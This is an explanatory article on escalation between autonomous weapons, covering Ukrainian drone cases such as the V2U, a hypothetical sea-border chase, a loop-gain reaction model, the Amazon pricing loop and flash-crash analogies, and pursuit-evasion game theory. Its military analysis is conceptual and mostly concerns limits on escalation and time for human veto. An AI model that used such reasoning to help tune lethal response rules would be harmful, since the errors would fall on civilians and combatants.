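# Escalation and de-escalation between autonomous weapons in pursuit and combat

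## Autonomous weapons and the meaning of escalation

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once someone has activated it, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Escalation is a rise in the intensity or scope of a conflict that at least one side regards as significant. When autonomous weapons from opposing sides meet, each reacts to what the other does, and the reactions can come faster than people can follow. A chase at sea can then turn into an exchange of fire that nobody on either side chose.

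### Who decides to attack

Al-Monitor's *'A moral red line'?* (2026) quotes Jean-Marc Rickli of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, who defines such a weapon in much the same way, as one that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator taking part in any of those tasks. Taken literally, this definition covers some old weapons. Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French Institute of International Relations points out in the same article that an anti-personnel mine is autonomous, since it explodes when someone steps on it. But unlike the newer drones, a mine cannot take part in a back-and-forth, because it has one reaction to one stimulus and cannot follow anybody.

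There are three levels of human control over an attack. With a human "in the loop", the weapon may find a target by itself but waits for a person to approve each attack, so it doesn't meet the definition of an autonomous weapon. With a human "on the loop", the weapon attacks unless a person vetoes it in time, so it counts as autonomous. With a human "out of the loop", nobody can approve or veto an attack after launch.

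How useful a veto is depends on how much time the operator has to use it. Suppose the picture takes one second to reach her, she needs ten seconds to make sense of it, and her order takes one second to travel back. She can stop a weapon that waits 20 seconds before firing with eight seconds to spare, but one that waits five seconds will fire before she has decided, even though both nominally have a human on the loop.

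Governments word their positions loosely enough to leave room for either. The United States asks for "appropriate levels of human judgement", as Al-Monitor reports, while France wants a human to remain in the decision-making loop. Amy McAuliffe, a specialist in weapons technology at the University of Notre Dame, compared the two sides of the war in Ukraine for Salon. Ukrainian defence ministry rules require a person to verify the target in the final stages. Russian officials also speak of human control, but they stress the ability to alter, limit or switch off a system, and do not insist that anyone verify a target before the strike. (Governments scheduled a United Nations conference in Geneva for November 2026 to discuss curbs on such weapons.)

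### What is in use in late 2026

Much of the artificial intelligence aboard drones in Ukraine is not fully autonomous. McAuliffe writes that in November 2025 a Ukrainian first-person-view drone (a small aircraft that a pilot flies by video) lost its link to the operator but still struck a probable Russian tank. The operator had already picked the tank, and the software only steered the last stretch. One Ukrainian module steers the drone this way for the final 500 metres. Even drones with this much autonomy seem to make up a small percentage of the millions that both sides have deployed, though there are no reliable counts.

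The key feature of Russia's V2U strike drone is its ability to search for and select targets by itself, according to Ukraine's Defence Intelligence (Hubina, *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone*, 2025). The drone carries an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small computer made for robots and cameras, and probably navigates by comparing its camera images with stored photographs of the terrain. Early examples had a mobile-phone modem through which a pilot could take over. By September 2025, the radio specialist Serhii Beskrestnov had examined three that had no communications link of any kind, according to Telegraf's *Угроза будущего* ("Threat of the Future", 2026).

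The V2U's hardware is therefore fairly well established, but what any particular drone did on a given flight is much less certain. A drone with no link either chose its own target or flew to one that somebody had loaded beforehand, and an investigator cannot determine which from the absence of a modem.

The best-documented attack came on 6 July 2026, when a Russian drone exploded near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* cites New York Times reporting based on Ukrainian officers, drone experts and the specialists who examined the wreckage. Operators had sent the drone to that petrol station, but software reportedly trained to recognise propane tanks picked the target on the final stretch. The drone then failed to get round a nearby building and exploded beside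 it. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* adds that it flew in a group of about half a dozen, none of which emitted radio traffic. The onboard computer was unencrypted, so investigators could read the terrain images and the code listing the classes of object to attack.

*Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that experts believe these were the first deaths Russia had inflicted without a human in the loop. McAuliffe calls the same strike a "less comprehensive" form of autonomous targeting than the V2U's, because people had chosen the place. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) says that the operators selected a category of target, not a victim. These descriptions are compatible, because the drone made the final choice of target but only among the objects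 on one site. The three people died because it flew badly on the way to something else.

The Ukrainian cases rest on weaker evidence. An account of a test near Chasiv Yar, a town west of Bakhmut, in about mid-2024 surfaced in June 2026. According to Castellanos-Jankiewicz, ten drones hit a field and killed at least two soldiers, and the drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy said that AI had identified the targets. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) treats the story as unconfirmed. McAuliffe notes reports that the drones were preprogrammed, in which case they may not have selected targets at all. Kokhanovskyy's own description ("we know everything will be dead") does little to resolve this, since a weapon that kills everything in a marked field may not be selecting much. Ukraine's former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, has also said that Ukraine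 struck fuel storage and military equipment in occupied Crimea with a drone that chooses targets and has no radio link to a pilot. He added that Ukraine has not mass-produced the drone.

Some drones hunt other drones. Jamming does not work on an aircraft with no link to jam, and Telegraf describes interceptor drones as the only effective and cheap defence against the V2U. *Defence forces shot down Russian V2U UAV equipped with artificial intelligence*, a report by the Ukrainian news site Censor.NET, describes how a Ukrainian unit used Sting interceptors to bring down a V2U, which flies at 60 to 100 km/h. The report does not claim that the Sting is autonomous.

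None of these accounts describes a fight between two fully autonomous sides. One may have happened unnoticed, since few people would see a fight between two drones with no radio link, but the public evidence suggests such fights are very rare, if they happen at all. McAuliffe writes that a battlefield dominated by fully autonomous drones has "not yet arrived", although she thinks one with hundreds to thousands of them is plausible within the next few years. For now, predictions about how fully autonomous sides would fight each other have to be based on theory, simulations and incidents that involved people.

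### Drones A and B

No real case is available, so this one is hypothetical. Two states dispute a sea boundary. The southern state places it 10 km further north than the northern state does, and both claim the strip in between. Drone A patrols for the northern state and is programmed to treat that state's line as the border. Drone B, which belongs to the southern state, crosses that line heading north, and A chases it.

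Each drone has a camera, a search radar with a 15 km range, and a receiver that detects when another radar locks on to it. It also measures its own position, fuel and damage. Neither drone has information about the other's orders, fuel or programming, including which of the two lines the other side's engineers loaded.

A flies at 120 km/h and B at 100 km/h, and both carry a weapon with a range of 1 km. Suppose B is 4 km from A when it crosses the line, and then flies straight away from A. A gains on B at 20 km/h, so it needs nine minutes to close the 3 km that would bring B within range. B flies 15 km in that time.

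Either drone can follow, send a radio warning, lock on with its radar, fire a warning shot, fire to hit, or turn for home. Firing to hit would be an engagement: a single use of force by a weapon against a target. The choice among these actions comes from the response rule, the part of a machine's programming or learned policy that sets its reaction to what an opponent does. (It may include limits on what the weapon can do.)

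People can still intervene while the radio works. An operator on the northern coast has 20 seconds to veto any shot by A. The southern operators can change B's route or call it home, but they can't veto its shots. If jamming cuts the links, each drone switches to its lost-link behaviour, which is what its programmers told it to do when it loses contact. Unless that behaviour forbids firing, A loses its human on the loop in the middle of a chase, without anyone having decided on the change.

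### What counts as escalation

The most useful classification for this case comes from *Dangerous Thresholds* (2008), a study for the US Air Force by Forrest Morgan, Karl Mueller, Evan Medeiros and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute. A series of major war games prompted the study. Events escalated in them, and in one game the escalation surprised both players and controllers. *Dangerous Thresholds* defines escalation as an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict that crosses a threshold at least one participant considers significant. More shooting therefore counts as escalation only if at least one participant thinks it changes the kind of conflict they are in.

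Such thresholds exist in the minds of the participants, and the two sides may draw them in different places. During NATO's air campaign in Bosnia in 1995, planners used Tomahawk cruise missiles against an air-defence target for purely practical reasons, but Serbian and Bosnian Serb leaders saw the missiles' first use as a major escalation. Something similar could easily happen over the disputed strip. A's engineers may regard a radar lock as a way to measure distance, while the southern navy regards it as the last step before a shot.

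Vertical escalation is a rise in intensity, such as the use of new kinds of weapon or attacks on new kinds of target, as when A moves from following B to firing at it. Horizontal escalation widens the area of the conflict, as when the northern state strikes the airfield that launched B. RAND adds a political dimension for changes such as more extreme war aims, and acknowledges that the categories overlap, since bombing closer to an enemy's capital might count as vertical, horizontal or both. Instead of the familiar escalation ladder, RAND prefers the image of people crossing a steep mountainside, with the worst outcome at the bottom. People climb a ladder deliberately but can fall down a slope by accident, and a conflict can also escalate without anyone trying.

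The classification also separates the ways in which escalation comes about, and B's crossing could be an instance of any of them:

- **Deliberate escalation** is a choice, made to gain an advantage, avoid defeat or send a warning. The southern government sends B over the line to show that it can.
- **Inadvertent escalation** follows from a deliberate act whose maker did not expect the other side to see it as escalatory. B's planners loaded the southern state's line and think of the flight as a routine patrol in home waters.
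- **Accidental escalation** follows from an act nobody intended. B's navigation drifts, and the drone strays across.

All three produce the same track on A's radar, so a response rule that reacts to the crossing will treat them alike, even though they need different remedies. RAND recommends deterrence against deliberate escalation, clear statements of each side's thresholds against inadvertent escalation, and training, discipline and proper rules of engagement to make accidents less likely. A stronger threat from the northern state would not prevent a crossing caused by a faulty receiver in B.

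The RAND study calls it almost axiomatic that "weapons do not escalate; rather, people escalate with weapons", but warns that faster and more lethal technology lets a force cross thresholds sooner. Autonomous weapons make the axiom harder to apply, though they don't quite refute it. If A locks on exactly as its engineers intended, and the southern navy takes this for the start of an attack, the escalation is inadvertent, and the deliberate act behind it was a decision the engineers made months earlier. If A mistakes B for a missile and shoots, the escalation is accidental.

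A learned policy is a harder case. Castellanos-Jankiewicz points out that machine-learning systems can find and exploit opportunities that their designers did not foresee. Suppose A learned a manoeuvre in training that no engineer saw in testing, and the southern side mistakes it for an attack run. Nobody meant the drone to do this, so under the definition it is accidental escalation. But nothing malfunctioned, so better maintenance would not have prevented it.

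### The end of an encounter and the end of a conflict

De-escalation is a fall in the intensity or scope of a conflict, whether or not the dispute is settled. Disengagement is the end of a single encounter because one or both sides break off. Either can happen without the other. If A runs low on fuel and goes home, the two drones have disengaged, but the conflict has not de-escalated if the northern state sends four armed drones to replace it. If A switches off its targeting radar but keeps following at a distance, the situation has de-escalated while the encounter continues. Ending a war requires governments to agree to end it or to give up, and even then both may go on claiming the strip.

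If one state's drone shoots down another's, the two governments decide whether to treat it as a clash between their states. *Wars Are Not Accidents*, from the MIT Center for International Studies, argues that provocative incidents can escalate a crisis but that truly inadvertent wars are rare, since few conflicts in history have broken out without policymakers' authorisation. This is a good reason to doubt that the loss of one drone will start a war.

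That history is less reassuring about fights that stay below the level of war, because almost all of it comes from a time when people had to carry out each move and could refuse or delay. Ten autonomous drones could destroy ten others before any minister heard about the first shot. Ministers would then have to respond to a fight they had not ordered. HCSS, a Dutch institute for strategic studies, warns that not losing becomes a goal in itself once a crisis has begun, whether by accident or deliberately.

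## How automatic responses drive each other upwards

Two response rules can each look moderate and still escalate a fight together, because each side's output is the other side's input. In the 1930s, the British meteorologist Lewis Fry Richardson wrote equations for this kind of feedback in arms races. In his model, each state arms partly in proportion to the arms its rival already has. The simpler version below replaces stocks of arms with the force of a single move, and the two sides take turns.

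### A reaction model

Give every move in the encounter between drones A and B a score for its force. Suppose a radio warning scores 1, a radar lock 2, a warning shot 4 and a shot to hit 6, with scores in between for closer passes and sharper turns towards the other drone. A's response rule multiplies the force of B's last move by a coefficient p, and B's rule multiplies the force of A's last move by a coefficient q:

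A's next move = p × B's last move

B's next move = q × A's last move

Once each side has replied, the force has been multiplied by p × q, which is called the loop gain. The exchange grows if the loop gain is above 1, dies out if it is below 1, and continues at the same level if it is exactly 1.

If A opens with a radio warning and both coefficients are 1.2, B replies with 1.2 times the force of the warning, A with 1.44 times, B with about 1.73 times, and so on. A reaches a radar lock with the fourth response, a warning shot with the eighth and a shot to hit with the tenth, when the force is about 6.2 times that of the radio warning. Each response is only a fifth more forceful than the action it answers. With both coefficients at 0.8, ten responses reduce the force to about 0.11 times that of the radio warning.

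| A's coefficient | B's coefficient | Loop gain | Force after ten responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.44 | 6.19 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.11 |
| 1.5 | 0.8 | 1.20 | 2.49 |
| 1.5 | 0.6 | 0.90 | 0.59 |

When one drone overreacts and the other underreacts, the exchange can either grow or die out. If A's coefficient is 1.5 and B's is 0.8, it grows, even though B always replies more mildly than A has just acted. Lowering B's coefficient to 0.6 makes the exchange die out, although A still overreacts every time. An engineer who knows only her own drone's coefficient therefore can't tell whether an encounter will grow.

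She may not know even that much, because the rule responds to the software's score for the other side's move. Suppose A locks on with its radar, which its own engineers score at 2 but the southern engineers score at 5. B's coefficient is 0.8, so B replies at 4, with a warning shot. B's rule is designed to calm the exchange, but relative to the score A's engineers gave the move, its coefficient is 2. If both coefficients are 0.8, a 25% overestimate on each side is enough to raise the loop gain to 1.

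Richardson also included a constant for grievances that exist whatever the rival does, and a similar constant could keep A and B from ever fully de-escalating. If each drone adds 0.4 to every response just because the other is in the disputed strip, then even with coefficients of 0.8 the force settles at 2 (since 0.8 × 2 + 0.4 = 2), and the drones keep their radars locked on each other until one of them runs low on fuel. Limiting the drones to the four scored moves could also prevent de-escalation. A rule that called for 3.2 in reply to a warning shot would have to either drop to a radar lock or repeat the warning shot. If it always rounded up, it would repeat the warning shot every time, and the force would never come down.

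### How long the exchange lasts

If the coefficients make the force grow, the response time determines how long anyone has to intervene. If each drone takes half a second to respond, escalation from radio warning to shot takes five seconds. The northern operator needs 12 seconds to stop a shot, so she would be too late to prevent it.

While the radio works, A waits 20 seconds before each shot so that its operator can veto it. Two of A's moves in this exchange are shots, so the waits lengthen the exchange from five seconds to 44. If jamming cuts the link and A's lost-link behaviour permits firing, the exchange takes five seconds again.

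Stopping one shot is also much easier than working out that two programs are provoking each other, or getting someone in the southern navy on the phone. Jürgen Altmann, a physicist, and Frank Sauer, a political scientist, expect communication to take up to a few seconds but thinking to take a few minutes. (Their 2017 paper, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, argues for a ban on autonomous weapons, and both belong to a committee that works for arms control of military robots.) Ten responses would last three minutes if each drone took 18 seconds over every move. The loop gain would still be 1.44 and the last move would still be a shot to hit, but people would have had a chance to prevent it.

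### A book about flies

In April 2011 the biologist Michael Eisen found two new copies of an out-of-print textbook on fly genetics for sale on Amazon, the cheaper one at $1,730,045.91. Used copies started at $35.54. Eisen followed the listing for days and worked out how the two sellers' software set the prices (*Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, 2011). Once a day a seller called profnath set its price to 0.9983 times that of its rival, bordeebook. Some hours later bordeebook set its own price to 1.270589 times profnath's. Profnath presumably wanted to be slightly cheaper than its rival. Eisen guessed that bordeebook did not own the book and needed a margin to buy profnath's copy if a customer ordered it.

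The loop gain was 0.9983 × 1.270589, or about 1.268, so the prices rose by nearly 27% a day and doubled about every three days. The price peaked at $23,698,655.93 on 18 April. The next day profnath's price fell to $106.23, and bordeebook's soon fell to $134.97. If the climb had begun at $134.97, it would have taken about 51 days to reach the peak.

This is an unusually clear real example of the model. Eisen never saw either program, but the same multipliers, to several digits, fitted the prices for a week. He also states the condition that the product of the two sellers' factors is above 1. Profnath's rule on its own only cut a price slightly, and nobody looking at it would have called it aggressive.

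The episode stayed harmless mostly because it was slow. The loop ran only about once a day, according to Techdirt's *The Infinite Loop Of Algorithmic Pricing On Amazon*, which left weeks for somebody to notice. At one cycle per second, the same 51 steps would have taken less than a minute.

### The flash crash

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share indices that were already down more than 4% fell another 5 to 6% within minutes, then rebounded almost as fast. Staff of the two market regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission, reconstructed the events in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). The blog post *Flash Crash report released* (2010) reprints the report's summary.

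At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program's target rate was 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell at great speed, probably bought many of the first contracts and soon began to resell them. Their trading raised the volume, so the fund's program sold faster. Between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27, the high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts, largely among themselves, but their net holdings rose by only about 200. The price fell another 1.7% in that time. Then an automatic circuit breaker paused trading for five seconds, and prices steadied. The fund's program sold all 75,000 contracts in 20 minutes. An earlier sale of the same size, which involved some human traders and programs that took account of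 price and time, had taken the company more than five hours.

The evidence for a loop gain above 1 is much weaker for the crash than for the book, although people often describe the crash as a spiral of algorithms. The fund's program had a coefficient of only 0.09, so each contract it sold would have had to set off more than ten contracts' worth of trading by others to make the program sell more than one further contract. The frantic reselling makes that conceivable but doesn't establish it, because traders had plenty of other reasons to trade heavily that afternoon.

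Another, simpler explanation is that a very large seller met too few buyers. In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues examined four days of trading records for the contract and found that all the short-term intermediaries together never held a net position of more than 6,000 contracts, compared with the 75,000 on sale. Feedback may have made the fall faster and deeper, but the fall could have happened without it.

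The more important finding for weapons is that the high-frequency traders' programs followed the same trading pattern when prices collapsed as they had on the three days before. Somebody who tested the programs on those earlier days would have found nothing wrong.

### The flash war argument

The American defence analyst Paul Scharre made the term "flash war" familiar with his book *Army of None* (2018). It stands for a military version of the flash crash, in which opposing machines fight their way to a higher level of violence before anyone can stop them. Altmann and Sauer's article contains the argument in full, with the fly book and the crash as evidence. It has four premises:

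1. The response rules of two opposing forces interact in ways that neither side can predict.
2. The two sides can't test their rules against each other beforehand.
3. The machines act faster than people can intervene.
4. Nobody can undo what the machines have done.

If all four are true, a small error could have very large effects. Altmann and Sauer describe two swarms of drones waiting close together during a political crisis. Each has to react to signs of an attack within a split second, because a swarm that delays may lose its chance to fire. If one side's software misidentifies sun glint as the flame of a rocket, the reactions that follow could escalate the crisis into war or, if war has already begun, make it more violent.

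Altmann and Sauer consider it technically impossible to foresee every outcome of an encounter between swarms. This seems right, and prediction gets harder as more systems interact. Eisen remarks that even two sellers using simple pricing algorithms produced a surprise, and that with more than two the results could be stranger and harder to untangle.

But a designer can limit an exchange without predicting it. If A's coefficient is 0.5, the exchange can grow only if B more than doubles the force of everything it receives. Or the engineers can stop A from going beyond a warning shot unless a weapon has hit it. Until then, A's responses stay at 4 or below, however oddly B behaves. Machines may be better suited to such restraint than people. Altmann and Sauer report that some proponents hope a drone could delay returning fire because it has no instinct for self-preservation.

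Weak responses are therefore available, but it is less clear that states will choose them. In 2016 the US deputy secretary of defense, Robert Work, said that his country would not delegate lethal authority to machines, except for things that happen faster than people can react, but conceded that a rival who did so might force it to reconsider. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes a scenario in which political pressure has a similar effect. Leaders show toughness in negotiations by tightening their red lines and coding them directly into border drones. One breach triggers an automatic response that crosses a more serious red line, and a leader who tries to loosen the rules looks weak. The scenario ends in a global war that kills almost everyone. It is fictional, so it is not evidence that any of this is likely, but leaders'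 incentive to look tough is familiar and would also apply in a dispute over a small strip of sea.

The northern engineers can't test drone A against the real drone B. Altmann and Sauer doubt that any state would let outsiders inspect its weapons' software, and add that the state could change the software back within minutes of an inspection. The north can test A against thousands of simulated opponents, but these will behave only in ways that northern engineers have thought of. The high-frequency trading programs traded against their real rivals every day, and this still did not reveal what would happen on 6 May.

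Michael Horowitz, an American political scientist, replies to such arguments that militaries want their systems to work. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz (2026) notes that modern forces test weapons strictly, and that difficulty in validating AI is a key obstacle to its adoption in the American military. If so, generals may decide not to use a rule they can't test. However, he is writing mostly about nuclear forces, where the reasons for caution are among the strongest. Russia's use of the V2U suggests that a state at war will accept much more risk with a cheap strike drone.

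The ceiling on A's responses also partly weakens this premise. The engineers don't need B's code to check that A never goes beyond a warning shot unless hit. They need to test A and be confident that it can recognise a hit. Testing A alone won't show them whether A will win or what B will do next. An army that only wants to limit escalation can therefore do much of its testing alone, but its task is harder if it also wants to win.

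The strongest objection to the whole argument is that drones face physical limits. A price can rise by 27% without anything moving, but a drone has to fly to its target and hit it with a weapon it carries. The two response rules might reach "shot to hit" within five seconds of B's crossing, but A, 4 km behind, would still need nearly nine minutes to get within range. If B turned round and flew at A, they would close at 220 km/h and be in range after 49 seconds, which is enough time for an alert operator to intervene but hardly enough for a minister to do so.

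The Cold War offers a larger version of this. Both superpowers received false warnings of nuclear attack, from causes that included sunlight on clouds and a training tape loaded by mistake. Altmann and Sauer rightly credit human judgement with the restraint that followed. In the best-known case, in 1983, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov reported a malfunction when his system showed American missiles on the way. But people had time to exercise judgement only because the weapons had so far to travel, which took 10 to 30 minutes for a missile and hours for a bomber.

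Ammunition also limits escalation. If A and B carry four rounds each, they can exchange at most eight shots, whatever their coefficients are, so for a lone pair over open water the model's exponential growth ends quickly. Any further growth has to come from other machines joining in, which is quite possible. Something similar happened in the flash crash, when traders who bought cheap futures and sold the corresponding shares carried the selling from one market into another. A drone that calls for help when fired on would spread the fighting in the same way.

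Automation can also give people more time. Horowitz points out that software that recognises a missile launch sooner gives a leader longer to think. In *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019), Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green expect well-used automation to reduce accidents and give people more time in nuclear crises, but they also warn that the need to fight at machine speed could make unintended escalation more likely. If A identifies B at 15 km instead of 4 km while the two are flying towards each other, the northern operators gain three minutes. Whether that helps depends on whether the navy leaves that time to the operators or lets A open hostilities three minutes earlier.

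Horowitz's 2026 article takes up another worry from his *When Speed Kills* (2019), which applies even without a flash war. Governments may fear losing a conventional war so fast that they would have no time for a reasoned decision about nuclear weapons. They might then prepare to launch on warning, or give local commanders advance permission to fire. In the model's terms, each side would cut its response time because it expected the other to be quick. Horowitz thinks the danger may be overstated, since nuclear war plans already allow for rapid setbacks.

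**Military escalation cannot be cancelled afterwards.** Nobody bought the fly book at $23 million, and profnath lowered its price. After the flash crash, the exchanges and the brokers' regulator agreed to cancel all trades made at prices 60% or more away from their level at 2.40 p.m. These numbered more than 20,000, some at a penny a share and others at $100,000. Altmann and Sauer point out that such rescues were possible because an authority above both parties could enforce shared rules. Two navies have no such authority above them, and even if they did, it could not reverse any deaths.

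This is the hardest of the four premises to dispute as it stands, but it covers only the damage, and a government can still decline to retaliate for damage it cannot reverse. If A destroys B, the southern ministers can take a week to decide how to respond. They have less freedom if the exchange has already killed sailors, or if their remaining drones are still fighting while they deliberate. A RAND wargame published in 2020 looked at how people respond to the loss of machines.

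### Where a flash war is most plausible

Altmann and Sauer restrict the argument to fights in which both sides have autonomous weapons, which excludes most of the fighting in Ukraine. If people control one side's weapons, a person makes every second move, and the loop of responses can run no faster than that person reacts.

The remaining cases depend mainly on whether a weapon takes effect faster than a person can understand what is going on. If the weapon is slower, people get a chance to intervene even if the software responds instantly. This is true of missiles fired across an ocean, and of two patrol drones that notice each other from several kilometres away. The argument applies best to weapons that are nearly instantaneous and hard to exhaust, most obviously attacks on computer networks, but also electronic jamming and lasers. Because cyber and electronic warfare are faster than human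 reactions, Work named them as the fields where the United States would let machines act alone. People are therefore likely to interrupt the feedback least in fields where it may not directly kill anyone, though an attack that disabled a radar or a command network could easily alarm people who control deadlier weapons.

Altmann and Sauer worry most about close combat between swarms. The weapons have to travel perhaps only a few hundred metres, and there are enough drones to continue an exchange after the first ones run out of ammunition, so this scenario holds up fairly well against the physical objections. Its weakness is the assumption that both sides will deploy strong response rules side by side in a crisis, which governments would have to choose to do in advance.

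A and B move from one kind of case towards the other during a single chase. At 4 km their response rules can do little harm in five seconds, but at 1 km, with the radio jammed and firing permitted, A could shoot B down in that time.

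## Pursuit as a game of capture, escape and retreat

A can shoot B only from within 1 km, and whether it gets that close depends on the drones' speeds, the distance between them and how far B has to fly to be safe. Pursuit-evasion theory, the mathematics of chases, is used to determine whether the pursuer can force a capture or the evader can force an escape. Rufus Isaacs, an American mathematician, developed it at RAND, where he worked from 1948 until the winter of 1954–55. According to *Rufus Philip Isaacs and the Early Years of Differential Games*, the theory appeared only in internal RAND papers until Isaacs published his book *Differential games* (1965). The book's first four chapters are revised versions of those papers.

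### Who can force the outcome

Heymann, Ardema and Rajan (1985) summarise Isaacs's framework in the NASA technical paper *A Formulation and Analysis of Combat Games*. The state is the set of numbers that describe the situation at one moment, such as each side's position and speed. The controls are what each side can choose, such as its heading. A set of equations describes how the state changes for each pair of choices. The payoff is a number that the pursuer tries to make small and the evader tries to make large, most simply the time until capture. Capture happens when the state enters a region called the capture set. For A, this set contains every state in which B is less than 1 km away.

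Isaacs distinguished two questions about such a game. The first, which he called the "game of kind", is whether the pursuer can force a capture. The second, the "game of degree", is how the pursuer should move to capture the evader as soon as possible, and how the evader should move to hold out as long as possible. A surface called the barrier divides the states where the pursuer can force a capture from those where the evader can escape.

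The barrier is easy to find for a straight-line chase. Suppose B has turned for home and flies south at 100 km/h towards the northern state's line, with A directly behind it at 120 km/h. Suppose also that A's programming makes it turn back at the line, so B is safe once it has crossed. Two numbers describe the state: the gap between the drones, d, and B's distance from the line, s, both in kilometres. A closes the gap at 20 km/h and has to close all but the last kilometre of it. B gets away if it reaches the line first:

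s / 100 < (d − 1) / 20, or s < 5 × (d − 1)

With a gap of 2 km, B can escape from up to 5 km inside the line. With a gap of 3 km, it can escape from anywhere in the 10 km strip, and with a gap of 4 km, from up to 15 km inside the line. If d is the gap and s is B's distance inside the line, both in kilometres, the barrier is s = 5 × (d − 1). B flies 5 km for every kilometre that A gains, so while both drones fly as well as they can, the state moves parallel to the barrier on a graph of s and d. It crosses the barrier only if one of them makes a mistake.

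Suppose B is 10 km from the line with a gap of 4 km, but circles on the spot to finish photographing something while A approaches at 120 km/h. After 30 seconds the gap is 3 km and the state is on the barrier. If B stays any longer, A can catch it just short of the line, about six minutes later. A southern operator watching the screen would see a drone well out of range with a clear route home, even though A could already force a capture.

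Real chases have many more dimensions, because drones turn, climb and run low on fuel. Heymann and colleagues warn that finding barriers becomes infeasible quickly as the number of dimensions grows, and that knowing the barrier doesn't tell either side how to fly. Researchers still solve small cases by hand. *Turret Escape Differential Game* (Von Moll, Fuchs and colleagues, 2023) analyses an evader trying to leave a circle before a gun turret at its centre can point at it. Even in this simple game, finding the barrier takes some work.

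### What a pure chase leaves out

Isaacs's pursuit games are zero-sum. Whatever one side gains, the other loses, so no result can be better than another for both sides. If the payoff is the time to capture, each extra minute that B survives gives B a gain and A an equal loss. An analyst can add A's fuel to the payoff, but then B gains from every litre that A burns.

Over the disputed strip, both states benefit if A turns back and B goes home, because both keep their drones and neither has an incident to explain. A zero-sum payoff can't represent this shared interest. In a zero-sum model, A has no reason to break off while a capture is still possible, and B has nothing to offer in exchange for being let go. The zero-sum assumption is reasonable for a missile chasing an aircraft, where a peaceful outcome has no value to the pursuing side, but it is a poor one for a patrol.

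The pursuit game also leaves out B's weapons. Heymann and colleagues argue that the roles of pursuer and evader make little sense when either side can destroy the other. In their game, either player can win, time can run out in a draw, or both can be captured. Each player prefers winning, then a draw, then joint capture, then losing alone.

In their example, two vehicles have weapons fixed to point forwards. One is more agile but begins in a bad position, almost within the other's field of fire. It may be caught if it only runs, but it may win if it turns its weapon towards the opponent while moving just far enough aside. The less agile vehicle should turn its weapon too, even if it will lose in the end, because the threat slows its opponent down. Turning to face the enemy can therefore be the best defence for both. But one vehicle's cameras and radar would see only the other vehicle's nose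 coming round, which looks the same whether the turn is for attack or defence.

Heymann and colleagues also describe players who are "locked into joint capture". Both would prefer a draw, but if only one player tries to delay the end, the other gets a chance to win. This can keep two drones from disengaging until both are destroyed, even though each ranks the outcomes sensibly, and making either drone more cautious won't necessarily help.

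### Paying the attacker to leave

Zachariah Fuchs and Pramod Khargonekar, engineers then at the University of Florida, added retreat to the game in 2011 in *Encouraging Attacker Retreat through Defender Cooperation*. The attacker in their game is faster than every defender and can always reach its target, so the defenders can protect the target only by making the attacker lose more than it gains by attacking.

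The game begins with two decisions. The attacker chooses to attack or retreat, then the defenders choose whether to make that course as costly or as cheap for it as they can. Only then does anyone move. The cost represents damage, or the risk of it, and builds up at a rate proportional to one over the square of the distance to each defender, so passing close to one is very expensive. The attacker should attack if

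value of the target ≥ cost of attacking − cost of retreating

where the defenders resist an attack with everything they have and make a retreat as cheap as possible. They can improve their chances from either end, by raising the first cost or lowering the second.

Suppose B is on its way to attack a northern radar ship that A is defending. The ship is worth 10 to B, but the attack would bring 12 in expected damage, leaving B at −2. If A lets B leave, B loses only 1, so it should leave. But if A chases B all the way home, B loses 4 by leaving, and attacking becomes the better choice. A's weapons and willingness to defend the ship are the same in both cases, so A would have caused the attack by punishing the retreat.

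Fuchs and Khargonekar work out three cases by computer. In the first, a single defender faces an attacker twice as fast. Attacking carries a penalty of 1.4 and retreating a penalty of 0.02, so the target has to be worth at least 1.38 to justify an attack. In the other two, four defenders converge on the attacker from several directions and force it to weave between them. This raises the threshold to 8.7 or 13.9, depending on where the attacker and defenders start.

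In the first case, nearly all of the deterrence comes from the threat to resist rather than from letting the attacker go. For one defender, the cost of an unlimited retreat is c / (d × (1 + v)), where c measures how dangerous the defender is, d is the distance at the start, and v is the attacker's speed as a multiple of the defender's. The speeds add because the defender flies directly away from the attacker, which helps to open the gap. If the defender followed the attacker instead, 1 + v would become v − 1, which at v = 2 would triple the cost of the retreat. In the first case, the cost would rise only from 0.02 to about 0.06, which would lower the threshold from 1.38 to roughly 1.34. Giving way presumably matters more if the attacker is already close to the defenders, as B might be after a long chase.

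The result depends on the strong assumptions that both sides know all the costs and that the attacker believes the defenders will resist. But once the attacker has committed to the attack, the defenders gain nothing by resisting, because the target is lost anyway. A response rule fixed in advance could make the threat to resist credible, but only to an opponent that knew the rule, and B has no information about A's programming.

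Fuchs and Khargonekar also leave out future encounters. A commander might reasonably object that an intruder allowed to retreat in good condition will come back. They don't count damage to the attacker as a benefit in itself either, although a state at war usually would.

The attacker must also be worth preserving. The model fits well for a patrol drone that costs millions and has a base to return to, but not for a cheap strike drone on a one-way mission, which will be destroyed whatever happens and so gains nothing from an easy route home.

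### Holding fire while keeping aim

An attacker could pretend to retreat, wait for the defenders to give way and then attack from a better position. Fuchs and Khargonekar propose that the defenders cooperate as long as the attacker keeps to its best path out, but resist for the rest of the game if it ever leaves that path. This is enough if retreat remains the better choice at every point on the path, because the attacker then has no reason to turn back.

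They assume the defenders can recognise a departure from the path, but A could easily mistake a gust of wind or a navigation error for one. Because the rule has no provision for forgiveness, a single misreading would lead to resistance until the end of the encounter.

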